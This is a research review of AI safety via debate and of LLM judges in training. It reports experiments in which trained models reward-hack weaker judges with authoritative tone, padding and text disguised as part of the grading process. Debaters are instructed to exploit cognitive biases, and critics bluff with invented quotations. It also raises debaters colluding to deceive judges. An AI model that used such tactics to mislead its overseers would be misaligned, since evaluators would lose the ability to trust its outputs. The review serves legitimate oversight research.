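Models can also be as accurate as people while reaching different verdicts. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate and people were right 70.1% of the time, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of debates. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 58%. Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the participants' ages, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. This raised its accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters also knew those details, but did not bring its verdicts on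 debates closer to those of the people it imitated. The average accuracy of model judges is therefore a rough guide to how accurate people would be, but not a reliable one to which arguments would fool them.

### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and took each group's majority verdict. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more.

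Most of this gain came from the debate. The groups came from three sets of participants, 58.6% of whom were right on their own after reading a debate. By the jury theorem, the majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, so voting added roughly the four points one would expect.

Discussing the debate did not significantly change judges' accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person instead discussed the debate with two models, one arguing for each answer, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%.

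Having groups of models vote did not improve results, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a question and reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without the consensus requirement, copies in the minority still changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. Copies that were alone in being right changed their answers more often (26%) than copies that were alone in being wrong (18%).

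Mixing models reversed this, and seven-judge mixed panels improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Those panels also had varied personas, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the mix of models or the personas helped.

### Debaters who exploit biases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, told debaters to play on the judge's weaknesses, unlike the experiments described so far. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions, which the judges had not read. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had found most suspicious.

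In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a technique aimed at a known bias. It built its later arguments around the facts it had presented first (anchoring), reasoned with a logical fallacy, added legal or forensic jargon, or padded its case. The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of these debates, and the other side used it in the rest. The story's facts stayed the same. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

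People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulative technique, and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. Half the difference, 8.6 points, is the average advantage of using a technique (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges sided with the manipulative debater in 174 of 297 debates (59%). The share was 62% among the 196 who also explained their verdict in writing. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, and none was significant on its own.

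Liu and colleagues screened the debates with six models. They kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulative side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore come from techniques that had already worked on at least one model, and an average attempt might have a smaller effect. But training a debater would also select for techniques that work, so the screening isn't unrealistic.

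The manipulation hardly changed overall accuracy because it helped the honest side as often as the dishonest one. Based on the reported counts, judges found the culprit about 60% of the time when the honest side used a technique and about 43% of the time when the dishonest side did.

A more troubling result is that people found the culprit in only 37 of 72 debates without manipulation (51%), so they were guessing or close to it. The experiment shows that style can sway an undecided judge, but not whether it would overturn a verdict that a good debate had made clear.

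| Study | Debaters | Could judges question them? | Before | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues, no manipulation | Language models | No | Not measured | Not tested | 51% |

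Human judges did better in experiments where they could question the debaters, and best where software also verified the quotations. The topics and debaters differ too much between experiments to conclude that either feature caused the improvement, but a judge who can only read a finished transcript cannot press a debater on a weak point.

In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and each extra point of confidence raised the odds of siding with the manipulative debater by 19%. Carro and colleagues had found the opposite: verdicts given at a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A developer could therefore improve accuracy by discarding low-confidence verdicts in Carro and colleagues' setting, but doing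 so in the detective debates would leave the judges most swayed by the manipulation.

Liu and colleagues asked judges about their practice in judging debates, practice in debating, familiarity with detective puzzles and familiarity with the bias itself. None of these reliably made judges more accurate or harder to sway. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, but this was a borderline result among many comparisons.

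Most judges could not spot the manipulation. When asked afterwards, 55% reported bias in manipulated debates, but so did 49% in debates without any. Only 30% could say which side had used a manipulation technique. These judges sided with the manipulative side less often than the others did (48% vs. 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit. Discounting a manipulative argument doesn't tell a judge who is right, since the honest side was the manipulative one in half of these debates.

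Speaking order seemed to matter more than the techniques, but differences in difficulty between the stories could explain the whole effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, although one would expect the last speaker to have the advantage. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two that judges found easiest.

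The judges' written explanations suggest what a better judge might do. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent colonel had large coat pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the other judges in 4 of 16. The comparison is partly circular, since anyone who suspected the culprit would mention the heel marks. Liu and colleagues propose checklists that make judges weigh the evidence and the replies to each argument before deciding, but haven't yet tested them.

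## Experiments that train a model against a weaker judge

Almost all the debaters described so far were not trained on the judge's verdicts. But safety debate, like RLAIF, is a training method, so each verdict changes the answers the judge sees next.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 fixed answers and gets 980 right. One of its 20 mistakes is to accept a wrong answer written in an unusual style. In a test, that mistake lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. In training, it gives the model a full reward on a question it couldn't solve, so the model writes in that style a little more often. If the judge keeps accepting the style, the model can eventually use it for most of its answers. The judge hasn't changed, but its 98% accuracy was measured on answers unlike the ones the model now writes.

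### Accurate judges that failed in training

In mathematics, developers often use a program to compare a model's final answer with the correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that such programs almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of the right ones because the model had written them in a different form. They had a small language model recheck the rejected answers, and the trained model's average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

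Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to check answers better. On fixed answers, it recognised 62% of the correct ones that the program had missed, up from 49%. But the model in training learned to exploit the improved checker, and its score peaked at only 55.6. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) also found, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers predicted exploitation poorly. A better predictor was how often the model already produces a flawed kind of answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

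A judge doesn't have to be weak to fail in this way. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. The answer format left no room for reasoning, so the model got only about 20% of the problems right. Training left its accuracy at about 20% but raised the share of its own answers that it accepted as a judge from 72% to 94%. Its wrong answers had become more convincing, and judges from other companies also accepted more of them. A panel that required three judges from different families to agree still passed 55% of them.

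Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks. Telling the judge to work out the problem and compare results didn't help, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading.

This remedy requires a strong judge. A judge that works out its answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptances can't exceed its error rate. Its error rate here was about 7%, so it could solve roughly 93% of the problems on which it had been accepting wrong answers. A judge that solves only 66% would reject correct answers to most of the others, which are the problems where rewards matter most for training a model that has overtaken the judge.

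Zhou also points out that a judge can't overrate a model by more than the share of its answers that are wrong, so a model that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80 points. When the models could reason and got 76–88% right, the judge overrated them by only 9 to 13 points.

### Tracking the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient

Reward alone doesn't reveal this kind of failure, because it rises whether the answers improve or the judge gets worse. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and counted a falling MCC as reward hacking. The MCC is calculated from the numbers of correct answers accepted (TP), wrong answers accepted (FP), wrong answers rejected (TN) and correct answers rejected (FN).

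MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table shows its value for three invented sets of 100 answers.

| Situation | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 63 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
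| The model exploits the judge | 65 | 63 | 28 of 35 | 91% | 0.28 |
| A critic exploits the judge | 70 | 20 | 2 of 30 | 22% | 0.24 |

In the middle row, the reward rises by 19 points while the model gets worse. In the last row, a critic has persuaded the judge to reject most correct answers. MCC falls in both cases, so it is useful for debate, where either side can mislead the judge.

### Choosing a stronger judge

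Using a better judge is a natural response to reward hacking, but it isn't obvious what "better" should mean. Kenton and colleagues wrote that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training, which suggests that the gap in capability between the two matters. The judge's own ability could also matter, regardless of how strong the model it grades is.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two with 12 pairings of a judge and a model in training, on school mathematics. The models in training had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Wang measured how far a judge had failed as (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀), where F₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepted before training and F is the share it accepted later. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller model's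 wrong answers to accepting 47%, which gives 0.31/0.84, or 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two of the pairings contradict the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead in size and skill over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, so by that explanation it should have lasted at least as long. But it reached the halfway point of the scale after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

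Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training failed less by the end (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between failure and the capability gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Twelve pairings were too few to show that the first correlation was stronger than the second. Judges of similar size from different model families also differed widely. With 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge failed by 0.37, the Llama judge by 0.67 and the OLMo judge by 0.85.

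Training against these judges did not make either model noticeably better. The largest average gain in accuracy on new problems was 4 points, and the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with the worst judge. Using the correct answers as the reward raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judges can't fully explain why the smaller model didn't improve.

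The study is a limited test of the weak-judge premise, because only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and that judge solved almost as many problems as the model (58.5% against 61%). In practice, changing the judge also changes the gap in ability between judge and model. Choosing the most accurate judge available is right under either explanation, but a frozen judge doesn't improve as the model does.

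### Judges that reason first

Letting the judge reason before its verdict is another way to strengthen it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some with reasoning first and some without, and then used the smaller models as judges to train other models.

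On fixed answers, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't were about equally good. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). In training, however, all the judges that didn't reason eventually gave high scores to outputs that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. Using a larger judge only delayed this, and adding a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it. When the model was trained against reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with the judges' own.

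Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind this apparent success and found that the model had learned to write text aimed at the grader instead of doing the task. The text misled gpt-oss-120b as well as the small judge, and it also misled GPT-4.1, which hadn't taken part in training. On a creative writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against such text didn't fix the problem.

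The successful reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Judges that reasoned but had learned only from the scores failed in the usual way, even though one of them matched gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers as closely as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge did. Perhaps a judge that learns to imitate another model's reasoning also acquires its blind spots, so a model trained against the imitator learns to produce answers that mislead the original too. If so, a stronger judge held back for checking may give false reassurance when the training judge learned from it.

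### Which of a judge's errors spread

A judge's mistakes matter more if they also affect how a model responds to other questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied whether this happens in 814 training runs. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept.

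A model rewarded for an isolated wrong answer memorised it for that question but changed little on new ones. Training with the correct answers, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions. The judge is absent when the model answers new questions, and its rewards can only favour answers the model already gives.

A judge's doubts about a whole category of questions spread to the model trained against it. Yue and Vance made one judge strict enough to encourage caution, and it then rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training set about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had known, even though it had never trained on those questions. When the researchers blocked that phrase, it gave the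 right capital 94% of the time. Overall accuracy and the share of unanswered questions didn't reveal the loss. Training against a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt.

These results come from recall of short facts, where a model can learn little except when its own answers are likely to be right. In mathematics, training can also improve the model's skills. Still, the results show that a judge's average accuracy matters less than whether its errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

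### Adding a critic to the training

Debate leaves the judge as it is and gives the evaluated model an opponent that is rewarded for exposing its errors. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a significant improvement with debaters who argued for assigned answers to reading questions. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate makes the proposer itself more accurate.

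The model in training was again a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was again the frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems itself. In debate training, the stronger model wrote a solution as proposer, then read it and wrote a short criticism as critic. The proposer's reward was still the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained directly on them.

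Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out validation problems peaked and then fell, and MCC fell steadily. The model increasingly relied on unjustified shortcuts, an authoritative tone and text made to look like part of the judging process, which appeared in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

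With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off at its peak instead of collapsing. Kenton and colleagues compared the peaks:

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic added 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points. Training on correct answers added 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points, so debate recovered 2.11/4.67, or about 45%, of the points lost by training against the weak judge instead of on correct answers. This percentage is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single run. If the true figure were at the lower end of its 95% interval (75.9%), debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident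 because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

The accuracy that debate preserves after the peak probably matters more than those two points. A developer with known answers could stop RLAIF at its peak and lose little, but a developer without them couldn't tell from the rising reward that accuracy had peaked.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two roles balanced, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns more slowly might take longer to exploit its judge, but slower learning alone wouldn't explain the higher peak.

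Two simpler methods did worse than RLAIF. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge based its choice on things other than correctness. Making the model write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, possibly because the formatting interfered with the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training on a fifth of the problems, and the model overfitted. Its skill in mathematics carried over to new problems much less well than its skill in convincing the judge. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while the mathematics varies. This fits another result from Yue and Vance, whose models gave new answers the same form as rewarded ones, such as a similar length, in every run that tested for this.

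In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but rose to about the usual peak with or without a critic, and the judge was again more reliable with debate. The reward had overridden the instruction, probably because solving a problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

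### A weaker judge and a second reply

To make the judge even weaker, Kenton and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the model exploited this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more. With that rebuttal, training against the weakened judge produced a model almost as accurate as training against the normal judge with only a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

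Rebuttals had added almost nothing with finished models, though Elasky and colleagues left open whether they would help in training. Against the weakened judge, the trained critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid attention to the mathematics again. Rebuttals may help less against a finished critic because it has not learned to bluff this way, so there is less to correct.

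The proposer also used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, which weren't well argued. Kenton and colleagues treat the result as only tentative evidence that extra rounds help.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar benefit without training any model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, and had a weaker judge score the resulting debates. It then selected the solutions with the best scores, to imitate what training would reward. On programming problems, selecting by the judge's verdict alone made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on abstract puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiment used only 28 questions, each of which the debater answered correctly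 less than 60% of the time. The pattern was broadly the same on 30 randomly selected questions of more varied difficulty.

### Critics that learn to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The critic was exploiting verbosity bias, which swap tests can't detect. Limiting messages to 50, 100 or 150 words, with an instruction and a penalty for going over, fixed this. The critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words it was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held.

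Kenton and colleagues now think that a trained debater will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They believe the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. Under another, it was supposed to make the strongest case against the proposer. Since the reward always favoured rejection, both critics learned the same habits. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of the problem.

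Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The proposer can keep improving despite these errors until the critic makes the judge reject right and wrong answers equally often. For example, if the judge accepts only 20% of correct answers but 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer is still four times as likely to earn a reward.

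Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task partly explains the difference between the two experiments. Qwen3-30B could already solve and judge most of the problems when training began, which they think led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. Speaking order alone can't explain the difference, because the critic spoke last both in Wells and colleagues' debates and in the main DeepMind experiment.

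It is hard to train a critic to be both persuasive and truthful. Kenton and colleagues rewarded one version for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so. They rewarded another for leading the judge to the right verdict, which included defending correct solutions, and it improved only slowly. The critic evidently could recognise errors, but the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent, or too hard to change, for the critic to learn how to explain those errors.

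Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to train. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, selecting the most effective criticisms barely improved on an ordinary prompted critic. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, however, a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF, so they consider joint training essential. The methods put different amounts of pressure on the proposer. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only pick out behaviour that the model already shows fairly often, whereas long training can make a rare trick common across questions. A fixed critic might therefore be able to handle best-of-10 or best-of-20 selection but miss the tricks that long training produces.

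### Limits of the DeepMind result

Kenton and colleagues trained only on problems with final answers that a program could check, but developers most need a model judge for tasks without such answers. Persuasion may be harder to tell from sound reasoning when there is no definite answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on such tasks with a stronger, held-out model in place of known answers, but Liu and colleagues found that a model can learn to mislead the stronger judge too.

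Scoring only the final answer also made the judge's work harder than debate theory intends. A solution can contain a bad step and still end with the right number, so a judge that sees the bad step may still have to solve the problem itself, which debate was meant to avoid.

The judge and the model came from the same family and had similar training, so the gap between them may differ in kind from the gap between a person and a far more capable system. Debate training also takes more steps to reach its peak, and teaching one model both roles may make each harder to learn. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable, or why it led to lower accuracy than training on correct answers.

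The researchers would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, so they mind less if the critic exaggerates, as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly. That reasoning depends on the proposer and critic competing. Models that already wanted to deceive the judge could cooperate instead, so the researchers propose starting debate training while a model is still too well behaved to collude.
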